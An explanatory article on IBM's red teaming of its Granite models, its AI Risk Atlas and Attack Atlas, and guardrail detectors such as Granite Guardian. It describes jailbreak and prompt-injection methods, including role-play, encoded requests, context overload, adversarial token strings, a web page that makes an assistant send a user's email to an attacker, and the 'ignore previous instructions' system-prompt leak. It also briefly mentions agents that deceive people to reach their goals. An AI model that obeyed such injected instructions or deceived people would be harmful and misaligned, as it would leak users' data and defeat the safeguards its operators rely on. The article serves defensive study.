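# IBM's red teaming of its Granite models, its risk and attack taxonomies, and the Granite Guardian classifiers

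## Granite, red teaming and the four things IBM publishes

Granite is IBM's family of language models for businesses. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Businesses use Granite to summarise documents, sort messages, extract names and figures from contracts and, increasingly, run software agents that carry out a task in several steps. IBM tests these models by attacking them, which is called red teaming. It has also published four things related to this work: a catalogue of AI risks (the AI Risk Atlas), a classification of prompt attacks (the Attack Atlas), a testing framework (ARES) and a family of classifiers that flag risky text (Granite Guardian).

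### The Granite models

Granite began as a closed product. IBM Research's *Granite Foundation Models*, a technical report last updated on 31 May 2024, describes granite.13b, an English-only model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Customers used it through watsonx, IBM's platform for building AI applications. In the report, IBM counted itself among the major providers of proprietary models, but it also listed its training datasets, which it called rare for such a provider.

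Later generations came with open weights, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines. NVIDIA's *IBM’s New Granite 3.0 Generative AI Models Are Small* describes the third generation as a family of open models, and IBM shipped two Granite Guardian classifiers alongside it. IBM released Granite 3.2 on 26 February 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification (IBM, 2025). Granite 4.0 followed on 2 October 2025, according to the date in Crouse's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (2025). Around that release, IBM announced three measures aimed at cautious buyers: certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems; cryptographic signatures that let customers check that a downloaded model comes from IBM; and a bug bounty with the security company HackerOne.

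IBM released Granite 4.1 in April 2026. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* lists language models of 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters, along with models for vision, speech and search and a new Granite Guardian built on the 8-billion-parameter model. Granite 4.2 followed in August 2026 in the same three sizes, mainly adding step-by-step reasoning before the model answers or acts. iMagazine's *IBM wypuszcza modele Granite 4.2* (2026) covered the release on the 26th.

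IBM first used the number 5.0 for two small speech models released on the same day as Granite 4.2. According to IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, the team skipped ahead because the design differed so much from the 4.1 speech models. One of the two is for non-commercial use only because IBM trained it on restricted data. By 2 December 2026, the date of Local Model Watch's *「granite-vision-5.0-4b-GGUF」4Bの文書理解ビジョン言語モデル* (2026), IBM had also released a 5.0 vision model for reading documents. IBM still had no 5.0 language model at the start of that month, when 4.2 was the newest language collection on its *Granite 4.2 Language Models* page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

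### Red teams, blue teams and three kinds of attack

A red team attacks a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses. A blue team builds the defences. Both terms are older than language models, but Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attack Atlas* that red teaming has changed. Researchers who attacked earlier AI systems typically altered an image too slightly for anyone to notice, so that a classifier mislabelled it. They could change very little, and the failure was easy to recognise. Someone attacking a language model can rewrite the whole prompt and needs only a keyboard and some imagination, and people may disagree about whether the reply is harmful.

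A developer who builds an application on a language model usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "answer questions about our products and nothing else". The model receives these instructions together with the user's text and cannot reliably tell which part came from whom. Attackers also exploit this structural weakness in several ways, which Rawat and colleagues separate partly by what the attacker has to know.

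A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its safety training was meant to prevent. The attacker needs some knowledge of what the model refuses and what sort of framing weakens the refusal. A typical attempt puts a forbidden question inside a game in which the model plays a character without rules.

In a direct prompt injection, the user types text meant to override the application's instructions. The attack relies on knowing the application's task. For example, someone who knows that a tool corrects spelling might ask it to "correct" and print its confidential system prompt. The output doesn't have to be dangerous in itself, so the request may never trigger the model's safety training.

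An indirect prompt injection reaches the model through material it reads for a user, such as a web page, an email or source code. The attacker must know which outside sources the application draws on. If an assistant can browse the web and open a user's mailbox, an attacker could plant an instruction on a web page to summarise the latest email and send the summary to an address the attacker controls. The victim is the user, who has typed nothing unusual.

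Companies open this last route when they use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model. A staff assistant might look up the current travel policy to answer a question about hotel limits. IBM Research put RAG first in its 2024 list of business tasks for Granite. RAG keeps answers up to date, but the model may also follow instructions contained in any document in the store.

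Applications built on the same model share the safeguards trained into it, so a jailbreak found in one may well work in others. An injection depends much more on the particular application, so a company that tests only the bare model will probably miss it.

### Guardrails, and how to score attack and defence

Retraining the model is the most thorough defence, but most companies cannot do it because they only have access to a model through somebody else's interface. Rawat and colleagues observe that guardrails have become the preferred alternative. A guardrail is a filter outside the main model that checks its inputs or outputs. For example, a guardrail might read each message to a shop's chatbot and block a request for weapon-making instructions before it reaches the chatbot.

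A filter on incoming prompts has to judge each attempt before the model replies, so it will also block many attacks that would have failed anyway. This makes it inherently stricter than a filter on responses and more likely to get in the way of ordinary users.

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a chosen judge counts as successful. If a team sends 200 attack prompts and the judge marks 30 of the replies as harmful, the rate is 15%. The rate can be wrong because the judge can be wrong. A simple judge searches replies for stock phrases of refusal, so it can miss harmful material that follows an apology and count an irrelevant reply without an apology as a success. Many teams now use a second language model as the judge, but its verdicts vary with its size and instructions, and a jailbreak prompt may work on it too. Even a correct count can mislead.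 Rawat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a request for malware with nonsensical code, which a researcher might record as a success although it endangers nobody.

They also say that academic teams and companies red team for different purposes. Academic teams compete for high success rates and often stop once an attack works. A company has to assume that some attack will work, so it wants to know how likely its own users are to send that attack and how much damage it would do.

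The basic scores for a guardrail are the true positive rate, the share of risky items it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags. A filter that catches 90 of 100 attacks and stops 2 of 100 ordinary questions has rates of 0.90 and 0.02. Even a low false positive rate can matter, because on a service with 100,000 harmless messages a day, a rate of 0.02 means 2,000 harmless messages blocked a day.

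Rawat and colleagues measured both rates for several defences, using 200 prompts from each of a range of public datasets. Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, caught 98% of the prompts in a set of harmful requests but only 3% in a set of jailbreak prompts. It wrongly flagged between 0 and 3% of harmless text. The team also trained a much smaller classifier, based on the language model BERT, which caught 82% of the same jailbreak prompts but wrongly flagged 29% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a dataset of awkward edge cases. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because the team had trained it on other portions of most of the same datasets. On two datasets not used in its training, it caught 71% and 94%. A guardrail's score on one dataset is a poor guide to how it will do on others.

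### What each of the four does

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service chatbot and worries that someone will get it to produce hateful language.

The AI Risk Atlas catalogues what can go wrong. Hateful output is one of the many harms it lists, so the retailer's lawyers, managers and engineers can all use the same word for it.

The Attack Atlas lists ways someone might cause a harm. Rawat and colleagues sort single-message attacks by the form of the prompt, such as a plain request, role-play or disguised spelling, and deliberately leave out the intended harm. Role-play can extract insults or instructions for a weapon, and a coded message can also extract insults. Some automated red-teaming methods therefore try every combination of an attack style from one list and a harm from another. This covers more cases, but it cannot find anything missing from both lists.

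IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* states that the company tests its Granite language models with ARES, an open-source framework, using both single prompts and multi-turn conversations in which the attack adapts to the replies. So IBM's testing goes further than the Attack Atlas, which covers only one round of interaction.

Granite Guardian reads prompts and responses while the application is running and flags those that carry a stated risk. It can flag an attempt before the main model has answered, or the result afterwards. The retailer's software can then block the message or pass it to a person. IBM Research describes the risks Granite Guardian looks for as dimensions "catalogued in IBM's AI Risk Atlas".

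### Why a seller to businesses needs all four

IBM mostly supplies models for applications that its customers write. Under Apache 2.0, those customers can download a Granite model, train it further and deploy it without asking IBM. By contrast, a company that offers its own chatbot to the public controls the whole product, including the system prompt and filters, which it can change quickly.

How safe the model is depends partly on how customers use it. In the 2024 technical report, IBM Research asked several models questions designed to provoke harmful answers and scored the replies for harmlessness from 0 to 1. The chat version of granite.13b scored 0.686 with no system prompt and 0.837 with the recommended one. Meta's Llama 2 chat model of the same size went from 0.575 to 0.856, overtaking Granite. The system prompt, a few lines of instructions that customers can delete, affected the scores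 more than the choice between the two models did.

Customers also differ in what they should count as a failure. Rawat and colleagues point out that a question about building a bomb is a warning sign in a general chatbot but may be legitimate in a defence organisation's own tool. A shop's chatbot needs testing for abusive input, but an application that summarises internal documents probably does not. IBM cannot decide in advance which risks matter to every customer, but it can offer a catalogue for each customer to choose from and tools for testing the finished application. Testing has to continue because a new system prompt, further training or new documents can each reopen a vulnerability. Nobody can test everything, so Rawat and colleagues advise starting with the most likely and most damaging attacks.

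The protection that IBM promised users of granite.13b on watsonx concerned intellectual property. If a chatbot insults a shopper or gives away a confidential file, that is mainly a problem for the company that put it online. The company may have to show a regulator or its own board which risks it considered and what it did about them, and a general assurance that the model is safe will not help much with that.

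Finally, the model may not be IBM's. IBM also offers OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on watsonx.ai, and Granite's safety training doesn't protect customers who choose that model. They can still filter it with Granite Guardian, which IBM designed to work with any language model, open or proprietary.

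## The AI Risk Atlas: how IBM catalogues what can go wrong

The AI Risk Atlas is a list of named risks, each with a short definition and an explanation of why it is a concern. It started as a set of tables in an ethics paper and became part of IBM's product documentation. The largest published version has 95 entries in five categories. IBM's *Responsible Use Guide* for Granite names it among the "cornerstones" of the company's approach to safety and ethics.

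### From an ethics paper to a catalogue

IBM's AI Ethics Board, which reviews the company's AI policies, research and products, published *Foundation models* in February 2024. The title refers to large models, such as Granite, that people can adapt to many tasks. A working group of 25 employees wrote the document, with Christina Montgomery and Francesca Rossi as executive sponsors.

The group listed 49 risks, by a count of its tables. It divided them into risks from what goes into a model, risks from what comes out, and "challenges", which included job losses and unclear ownership of AI-written work. It also labelled eight of the risks "traditional", meaning that earlier kinds of AI already posed them, and 18 "amplified", meaning older risks that foundation models make worse. It labelled the other 23 "new".

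IBM then moved the list into the public online documentation for watsonx. Several entries have a creation date of 6 March 2024 in IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, a guide to the company's open-source toolkit for linking risk catalogues. A year later the list had grown to 67 risks, and *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) printed it in full. The paper lists its 20 authors alphabetically. Three of them (Michael Hind, David Piorkowski and Kush Varshney) had also been in the ethics board's working group, and a fourth, Ambrish Rawat, was the first author of *Attack Atlas*.

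Some of the growth came from splitting entries. The 2024 paper's single entry for "prompt-based attacks" became four: prompt injection, prompt leaking, jailbreaking and prompt priming. IBM also added entries for attacks that copy a model or work out what was in its training data. Three other additions concern testing. One, "unrepresentative risk testing", covers tests whose inputs don't match what the model will receive in use. A few entries disappeared, including one on collecting people's data without their informed consent.

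### Four categories or five?

IBM's descriptions of the Atlas differ on the number of categories. Bagehorn and colleagues gave four in March 2025: input, inference, output and non-technical risks. Inference is the stage at which a trained model receives prompts. By 29 May the product documentation had a fifth category, for AI agents, which appears on IBM's page *Accountability of AI agent actions risk for AI*. When Bagehorn and colleagues revised their paper in July, they added the fifth category to the diagram and changed "four" to "five" in the text, but the next sentence still lists only the original four. IBM's project page for the Atlas also kept the four-category description.

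Five is the current number. An outside survey, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), also lists five. The July 2025 diagram breaks them down into what IBM calls dimensions:

| Category | Dimensions, with the number of risks in each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (called "input" in the paper's text) | Data laws 3, privacy 3, transparency 2, intellectual property 2, accuracy 2, value alignment 2, fairness 1, robustness 1 | 16 |
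| Inference | Prompt attacks 9, model-behaviour manipulation 3, privacy 3, intellectual property 2, accuracy 1 | 18 |
| Output | Misuse 6, value alignment 5, explainability 4, intellectual property 2, fairness 2, robustness 1, privacy 1 | 21 |
| Non-technical | Societal impact 8, governance 7, legal compliance 3 | 18 |
| Agentic | Governance 6, robustness 4, societal impact 4, fairness 2, privacy 2, value alignment 2, explainability 1, computational inefficiency 1 | 22 |

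The total of 95 is 28 more than in March, because IBM added 22 agentic risks and six kinds of prompt attack. This is IBM's latest published count, but the company revised entries again in October 2025, so the online catalogue may now differ.

The agentic category, which covers software agents that can act as well as answer, probably comes from *AI agents* (March 2025), an IBM paper with risk tables in the same style. The paper lists four characteristics of agents: people have a limited view of how they work, they choose their own tools, they become complex as a result, and some of their actions cannot be undone.

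Some of the agentic entries describe failures that a plain chatbot can't have. An agent may call the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong settings. It may repeat the same step forever, using up computing time. Attackers may also tamper with a database or service the agent depends on.

Other agentic entries closely resemble existing ones. Job losses, environmental damage and misplaced trust each appear once for AI in general and once for agents. The July paper also has two almost identically worded entries on agents' impact on human agency, one filed as agentic and the other as non-technical. In March the non-technical entry had covered false information that distorts people's choices. IBM seems to have overwritten that text, perhaps by accident. The number of distinct risks is therefore somewhat below 95.

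### One entry, field by field

The July 2025 version of IBM's *Prompt injection attack risk for AI* is typical of the security entries. IBM classifies prompt injection as an inference risk, places it under robustness and prompt attacks, and labels it "specific to generative AI", the current term for what the 2024 paper called "new".

IBM defines prompt injection as manipulating the structure, instructions or information in a prompt so that the model produces unexpected output. Rawat and colleagues define it more narrowly, as an attacker overriding an application's instructions. IBM's definition would also cover most jailbreaks, but the Atlas has a separate entry for jailbreaking, and IBM's *Jailbreaking risk for AI* puts it in a different group, "model behavior manipulation". That group also includes evasion attacks, the slight changes to an input that researchers used against earlier classifiers.

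The **Reason for concern** field contains a one-sentence warning that attackers can use injection to change the model's behaviour for their own benefit. The jailbreaking entry has the same sentence with the name of the attack changed. The six prompt attacks added in July 2025 share another stock text about possible harm to users or others. The field doesn't help readers decide which of these attacks to deal with first.

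**Public example.** IBM summarises a press article in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that manipulated chatbots could lead to scams and data theft. In the article's example, a user told Microsoft's Bing Chat to ignore its previous instructions and got it to reveal its hidden system prompt. The incident is real and easy to understand, but it fits the Atlas's separate entry on prompt leaking just as well, and it is much less serious than the scams and data theft in the warning.

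**Related risks.** The last field links an entry to similar ones in other organisations' catalogues. The toolkit's data links prompt injection, for example, to a group in MIT's catalogue for risks that arise after a model's release. Bagehorn and colleagues give the example of hallucination, when a model produces false statements. IBM links it to "confabulation" in a framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and to "overreliance" in a list from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. Confabulation means nearly the same thing as hallucination, but overreliance is what people do when they believe a false answer, and the Atlas has a separate entry for it. Linked entries are therefore worth reading together, but they may describe different problems.

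### What sorting by origin makes easy

Sorting by origin helps a company work out who can act on a risk. If the retailer with a customer-service chatbot downloads Granite and uses the model unchanged, for example, it has no control over the original training data. For most training-data risks, it can only read what IBM has disclosed and decide whether that is enough. It can test and filter prompts and replies itself, so its engineers can use the inference and output categories as a list of things to work on. Many of the non-technical risks, such as uncertain legal liability, are matters for lawyers and managers.

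The scheme also helps trace a leak. It has separate entries for confidential information in the training data, in a prompt and in the model's output. If the retailer's chatbot repeats a trade secret, staff can check whether the secret came from further training or from the system prompt. They can delete it from the system prompt in minutes, but may have to retrain the model if it was in the training data.

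Bagehorn and colleagues give three reasons for having a catalogue. They wanted a single source for known AI risks, so that people could discuss them in the same terms. They also wanted to find risks that nobody could yet measure or reduce well, to guide future research. Finally, they wanted to help companies decide which risks matter for a particular use. A company is meant to go through the list, plan a response to each relevant risk and record why it set the others aside.

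These are good arguments for a broad list with stable names, but they give little reason to sort the list by origin. The paper doesn't compare that choice with any alternative. It does explain the dimensions, which let readers go straight to the topics that concern them, such as fairness or privacy.

### Where the sorting breaks down

A risk's origin is often hard to identify. The Atlas has an entry for "toxic output", where the model produces abuse, and another for "spreading toxicity", where a person deliberately uses the model to produce it. Both are in the output category, although the second problem starts with a person. The difference matters to the retailer, because a bot that insults a polite customer needs a different fix from one that a prankster has manipulated.

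The agentic category adds to the difficulty because it groups risks by the kind of system involved. Take the earlier example of a planted web page that gets an assistant to send a user's email to an attacker. That one incident fits at least four entries:

- "indirect instructions attack", under inference
- "revealing confidential information", under output
- "attack on AI agents' external resources", under agentic
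- "exploit trust mismatch", also agentic, for attacks that cross from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one

A company that counts incidents by category could record this one under any of three. It would need its own rule for choosing, since IBM hasn't published one.

MIT's *The AI risk repository* (2024) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classifies them by kind of harm and by cause. The cause classification records whether a person or an AI system brought the risk about, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. A red team could use it to find every risk that people cause on purpose. With IBM's categories alone, the team would have to collect those risks from several places, including data poisoning under training data, prompt attacks under inference and unauthorised use under agentic. IBM's toolkit partly makes up for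 this by adding MIT's labels to Atlas entries. For example, it tags evasion attacks as human, intentional and occurring after release.

### Likelihood, severity and method

The *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* shows complete records for several entries. Besides bookkeeping such as dates and identifiers, a record contains the risk's description, concern, category and label, and links to other catalogues. It has no field for how likely the risk is, how much damage it could do or how much skill an attacker would need.

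The 2024 paper listed mostly the same consequences for each risk. For risks as different as data poisoning and toxic output, the working group warned of fines or other legal trouble, damaged reputations and disrupted operations. IBM had removed nearly all of this wording by July 2025. The removal made little difference, because a warning attached to almost every risk can't help readers rank the risks.

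A general catalogue has good reason to leave out severity, because it depends on how a model is used. A made-up answer about a shop's opening hours is a nuisance, while a made-up drug dose could kill someone. IBM warns in the entry "incomplete usage definition" that a model's relevant risks change as its use changes. There is less reason to leave out the difficulty of an attack, which depends partly on the technique, regardless of the target. IBM's *Mapping attacks on generative AI to business impact* ranks attack types by difficulty, drawing on tests by X-Force Red, the company's team of professional hackers, but the Atlas entries don't include those rankings.

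IBM leaves the assessment of Atlas risks to other tools and to the customer. IBM's *Expanding on ethical considerations of foundation models* describes a questionnaire in watsonx.governance, the company's product for overseeing AI projects. The questionnaire identifies Atlas risks that may apply to a project, and the person responsible for the project then assesses them. In *IBM enhances the capabilities of watsonx.governance with the new Model Risk Evaluation Engine*, Cassagnol and Hind announce another tool, which computes metrics for some of the Atlas's risk dimensions.

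The Atlas also had little on how attackers write their prompts until July 2025, when IBM added six entries. These cover direct instructions, indirect instructions, social hacking (such as role-play), encoded text, overloaded prompts and specially designed strings of characters, and their names come from the Attack Atlas. Their descriptions run to a sentence or two each, which is enough to recognise the method but not to build a test. The older entries next to them describe what the attacker achieves, so a role-play prompt that defeats a model's safety training counts as both "social hacking attack" and "jailbreaking".

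The atlas also covers some risks in much more detail than others. Prompt attacks have nine entries, while *Misaligned actions* is a single entry covering five quite different failures, from using an agent outside its intended purpose to an agent that deceives people to reach its goal. The only concern it gives is that such actions can harm people. A company that gave each entry equal attention would put nine times as much effort into prompt attacks as into all five of those failures together.

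The labels are also matters of judgement. In 2024 the working group called unclear legal responsibility for a model "new", but IBM later changed the label to "amplified". Fake images and recordings of real people moved from "amplified" to "specific to generative AI" between the March and July 2025 versions of the paper, though the technology hadn't changed much in those four months. The labels give only a rough idea of whether a company's existing controls might already cover a risk.

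### How much comes from IBM's own red teaming?

Bagehorn and colleagues say they collected the risks from earlier research, real-world examples and experts. They don't give a source for each entry, so nobody outside IBM can work out exactly how many risks came from each kind of source. The best available evidence is the public examples, which come overwhelmingly from outside the company.

The 2024 paper has about 30 examples. Most come from news stories, including ones about a lawyer who cited court cases invented by ChatGPT and a Samsung employee who leaked source code to the same chatbot. A few come directly from research papers, company reports or public bodies such as the FBI. For prompt-based attacks, the working group cited a *New York Times* article on researchers who found a short addition to prompts that defeated several models' safeguards. The jailbreaking page uses the same research,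 by Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety and the Bosch Center for AI.

None of the examples comes from IBM's own testing, but one involves an IBM product. In the 2018 Gender Shades study, outside researchers tested systems from companies including IBM and Microsoft that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women. IBM deserves some credit for including the study, although the finding was already well known.

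IBM's own research probably influenced the definitions more than the examples. Before generative AI became widespread, IBM Research had built open-source toolkits for measuring problems such as unfair decisions and vulnerability to manipulated inputs, and the Atlas has entries for both. The six newest prompt attacks are the clearest link to IBM's work on red teaming, since Rawat is an author of both atlases. But IBM publishes no test results even with these entries, so a reader can't tell whether any of the six has ever worked against a Granite model.

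IBM notes on the pages that the examples are only illustrations, and some entries don't have one. IBM's *Harmful output risk for AI*, which covers language that leads to physical harm, had none in February 2025. The agentic pages on accountability and misaligned actions have none either. Few companies had used agents for long when IBM added them to the Atlas in 2025, so some of the agentic entries may have been forecasts more than records of past failures.

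## The Attack Atlas: how IBM classifies prompt attacks

The six prompt attacks that IBM added to the AI Risk Atlas in 2025 are a short version of an older scheme, the Attack Atlas. Rawat and colleagues released it in September 2024 and presented it as a poster at a red teaming workshop at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Twelve of the 13 authors worked for IBM Research, where the other, Stefan Schoepf of the University of Cambridge, was an intern.

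The Attack Atlas paper is for people who have to defend a working application on a limited budget. It describes earlier classifications as too broad, limited to one type of attack, or too detailed for practitioners to use easily. The atlas has five families of attack, a label for mixtures of them, and 25 sub-types. The paper also reports an experiment on five detectors and makes six recommendations to red and blue teams.

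### Sorting attacks by the form of the prompt

Rawat and colleagues sort prompts by form and meaning. Form includes odd spelling, unusual formatting and length. Meaning includes attempts to manipulate the model, for example by appealing to its helpfulness. They do not sort by the harm the attacker wants to cause or by the prompt's origin, so a role-play prompt belongs to the same family whether a person typed it or a program generated it.

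This approach suits a company that runs a filter, because the filter has access to little besides the text. It is less useful for estimating how much effort an attack takes. Anyone can copy a role-play prompt from a forum in seconds, while inventing a new one that works may take days, and the Attack Atlas does not distinguish between the two.

### The five families

**Direct instructions**, which have no sub-types, are plain requests for something the application shouldn't provide. They work when a model has had little safety training, or when the training didn't cover the topic or the wording. Rawat and colleagues cite earlier research in which simple rephrasing made attacks more successful, so one refusal doesn't show that a model will refuse the same request in other words. They also mention that an attacker can place such instructions in outside material, such as a website.

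**Encoded interactions**, the largest family with 13 of the 25 sub-types, disguise the request or the answer. An attacker can misspell words, add irregular spaces, use a code such as Morse, or switch to slang or a language that was rare in the model's training data. An attacker can also split a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, bury it inside another task, or turn the forbidden word into the answer to a puzzle. A few sub-types disguise the answer by asking for it in a particular writing style or as a table or computer program.

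These disguises can work because a model can usually decode more kinds of text than its safety training covered. It learns codes and minor languages from its large training set, but developers tend to write refusal examples in ordinary prose and major languages. The model may therefore decode a disguised request but fail to refuse it. A small filter in front of the model may not be able to decode the request at all.

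In **social hacking**, the attacker tries to persuade the model as one would persuade a person. The best-known type is role-play, in which the attacker asks the model to play a character who would answer the question. Other attackers set the request in the past or in a hypothetical world, give long and official-looking instructions, tell the model to ignore its earlier rules, or use persuasion techniques from psychology. They may also include an invented conversation in which a model has already agreed to help.

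Developers train models to follow instructions and stay in character, but also to refuse harmful requests, and a well-made scenario makes these aims conflict. In one sub-type, the "leading response", the attacker asks for a reply that opens with words of agreement. A model chooses each word partly based on the words before it, so it is less likely to refuse once its reply has begun by agreeing.

In a **context overload** attack, the attacker fills the prompt with extra text, such as many examples of a model complying with requests, one phrase repeated many times, or irrelevant description that draws attention away from the request. Models learn from patterns within a prompt, so a long run of bad examples can outweigh what they learned in safety training. An attacker could also put the harmful part of a long prompt beyond the point where a filter stops reading. Rawat and colleagues therefore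 advise that a filter should accept prompts as long as the model does, reading them in chunks if necessary.

**Specialized tokens** are strings of characters that an attacker adds to a harmful request, and they usually look like gibberish. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A search program adjusts the string step by step, keeping the changes that make the model more likely to comply. The search usually requires access to the model's internal numbers, which partly protects closed models, but anyone can download Granite and run the search on their own computer. Rawat and colleagues note that updating the model sometimes makes the strings much less effective.

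The remaining label, **mixed technique**, is for prompts that combine several of these methods, such as a role-play whose key request is in code.

### Are attacks in the same family really alike?

Rawat and colleagues tested the families by measuring how similar prompts are. The usual method turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that prompts with similar content get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

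By this measure, public attack datasets differ a lot from one another, but the prompts within each are much alike, so a team that tests with a single dataset is sending many versions of much the same attack. When Rawat and colleagues merged the datasets by family, they found that prompts in the merged groups were more alike too, which they take as support for the scheme.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The researchers assigned whole datasets to families instead of sorting individual prompts. Of their 12 attack datasets, six contain direct instructions, four contain social hacking, one contains specialized tokens and one mixes several styles. None is dedicated to encoded interactions or context overload, so the result mostly concerns two of the five families. They also don't report how well the datasets would group by another feature, such as the harm requested, and any sensible grouping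 might have produced an improvement.

### Five detectors on 19 datasets

The detector experiment shows more clearly why the form of an attack matters. Rawat and colleagues used the 12 attack datasets and eight datasets of harmless text. These make 19 datasets in total because XSTest, the set of edge cases, contains both kinds of prompt and appears in both groups.

The five detectors work in different ways. Llama Guard 2 is a language model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Azure AI Content Safety is a commercial service from Microsoft. Vicuna-7b is an ordinary chat model, and its score reflects how often it refuses. SmoothLLM makes several slightly scrambled copies of a prompt and checks whether a model refuses them. The team trained the fifth, the small BERT classifier, on 60% of the data and used 20% for tuning and 20% for testing.

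Grouped by family, the lowest and highest scores on any dataset were:

| Share of prompts flagged | BERT | SmoothLLM | Vicuna-7b | Azure | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instructions (6 datasets) | 0.74–0.96 | 0.48–0.98 | 0.42–0.97 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.44–0.98 |
| Social hacking (4) | 0.82–0.99 | 0.20–0.84 | 0.14–0.69 | 0.01–0.87 | 0.03–0.81 |
| Specialized tokens (1) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
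| Several styles (1) | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Harmless text (8) | 0.00–0.29 | 0.04–0.39 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.03 |

With about 200 prompts per dataset, a score of 0.82 could easily be five points too high or too low, but many of the gaps are far larger.

In the row for specialized tokens, Vicuna refused only 1% of the prompts, but SmoothLLM stopped 81% of them because scrambling a few characters breaks the strings. Scrambling is much less effective against a role-play, which still makes sense with a few typos. SmoothLLM also wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless yes/no questions in the BoolQ dataset.

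In the social hacking row, Llama Guard 2 caught 81% and 78% of the prompts in the SAP and TAP datasets, but only 26% and 3% in the other two. Azure caught 1% and 2% in SAP and TAP, but 87% and 79% in the others. This is probably because Llama Guard 2 detects harmful subjects, while Azure detects attempts to override a model's rules. Programs generated the SAP and TAP prompts around harmful requests, whereas many prompts in one of the other datasets begin by telling the model to ignore its instructions. A company therefore can't tell which of these two detectors would stop an attack just from knowing that it is social hacking. The company also has to know what the attacker is asking for, which the Attack Atlas leaves out.

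BERT had the most consistent scores on attacks, but it had been trained on other prompts from ten of the 12 datasets, which gave it a big advantage because public datasets are so repetitive. Its 29% false positive rate on XSTest suggests that it had partly learned to react to alarming words. Rawat and colleagues explain that larger models handle such edge cases better because they have learned from much more text.

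Several of the same researchers repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), which compared 15 defences, including Granite Guardian. They left nine datasets out of training so that they could test their own classifiers on unfamiliar data. One of these, BERT, caught 92% of attacks from familiar datasets and 75% from unfamiliar ones. Its false positive rate, calculated from the paper's figures, rose from about 0.5% to 3%. The detection rate of DeBERTa, a similar small model, fell less, from 96% to 91%.

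Zizzo and colleagues offer two possible conclusions. If the public datasets represent real attacks well, small classifiers can compete with large models while using far less memory. BERT and the other small models needed about half a gigabyte or less, compared with 26 gigabytes for the larger version of Vicuna. If large models do cope better with new attacks, the public datasets are too limited to show it. The second possibility seems at least as likely, because they had only 376 unfamiliar attacks, compared with more than 10,000 harmless prompts.

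### Attack intent and attack success

Red teams usually count successful attacks. Rawat and colleagues argue that blue teams should also count attempts, which they call "attack intent". If someone sends the retailer's chatbot a role-play prompt and the chatbot refuses to play along, the red team records a failed attack, but the filter should still have blocked the message.

An input filter has to classify a prompt before the model answers. The same filter may also protect several models with different weaknesses, and a prompt that failed last month may succeed after the retailer has trained its model further.

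The distinction also affects how to read a filter's score. Suppose a team sends 100 attacks to a model and 20 succeed. The team then adds a filter that catches 90 of the 100. If all ten attacks it misses are among the 20 that work, the attack success rate falls from 20% to 10%. If the model would have refused all ten anyway, the rate falls to zero. The filter's true positive rate is 0.90 in both cases, so a company needs to test the filter and the model together.

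"Intent" is slightly misleading, since a filter can't detect what a user intends. A novelist who asks a chatbot to play a villain may write much the same opening as an attacker. A filter built on a broader definition of an attack attempt will turn away more of these users.

### Advice for red teams

Rawat and colleagues make three recommendations to red teams and three to blue teams. The first recommendation to red teams is to decide what the application is for before attacking it.

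Their second recommendation, to put likely and severe attacks first, affects a budget most. They cite research on real attackers, who mostly use simple and cheap methods. Searching for specialized tokens takes computing power and access to the model, while anyone can write a persuasive message and adapt it when a defence changes. They make an exception for unlikely attacks that would do great damage, which companies still have to assess for legal and ethical reasons.

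This is sensible advice for a company that can run only a few hundred tests. But an attack's likelihood can change quickly, because one that took a specialist weeks to find becomes easy to copy once somebody posts it online. The Attack Atlas also gives no estimate of how common, damaging or successful any family of attacks is, so a team needs other evidence to set priorities. Rawat and colleagues suggest looking at attacks in the application's own traffic and on social media, though a company that hasn't launched its product yet can use only social media.

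Testers who use automated tools still have to choose what to test. According to Rawat and colleagues, the attack generators PAIR and TAP tend to produce repetitive prompts and sometimes drift from the goal. Many studies also take their goals from one collection, AdvBench, and some use as few as 50 of its examples. A high success rate on those 50 may be weak evidence of how vulnerable the retailer's chatbot is.

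The third recommendation is to define success separately for each kind of test. Checking for a refusal is reasonable when the attacker wants harmful text, but it is no use when the attacker wants to overload the service or make the model reveal its system prompt. For system prompt leaks, the tester needs to check whether the confidential text appears in the reply.

### Advice for blue teams

Rawat and colleagues' first recommendation to blue teams is to block attempted attacks as well as successful ones. They want a filter to recognise variations of a dangerous request, including versions with odd spacing and translations into Spanish.

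Next, they advise against relying on one filter for every attack. A classifier can often spot elaborate role-play fairly easily because it is long and has a distinctive style. A simple rule can block malicious web addresses. If an application accepts only short English sentences, its filter may not need to handle Morse code or enormous prompts. A company should therefore write down its requirements first, including speed, memory and the inputs that the filter must let through.

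These two pieces of advice conflict, because a filter that blocks every possible attempt will also block harmless prompts that look similar. Rawat and colleagues warn about this but don't give a formula for balancing the two. Presumably a bank would accept more wrongly blocked messages than a site for writing fiction, and each would have to measure the effect on its own users.

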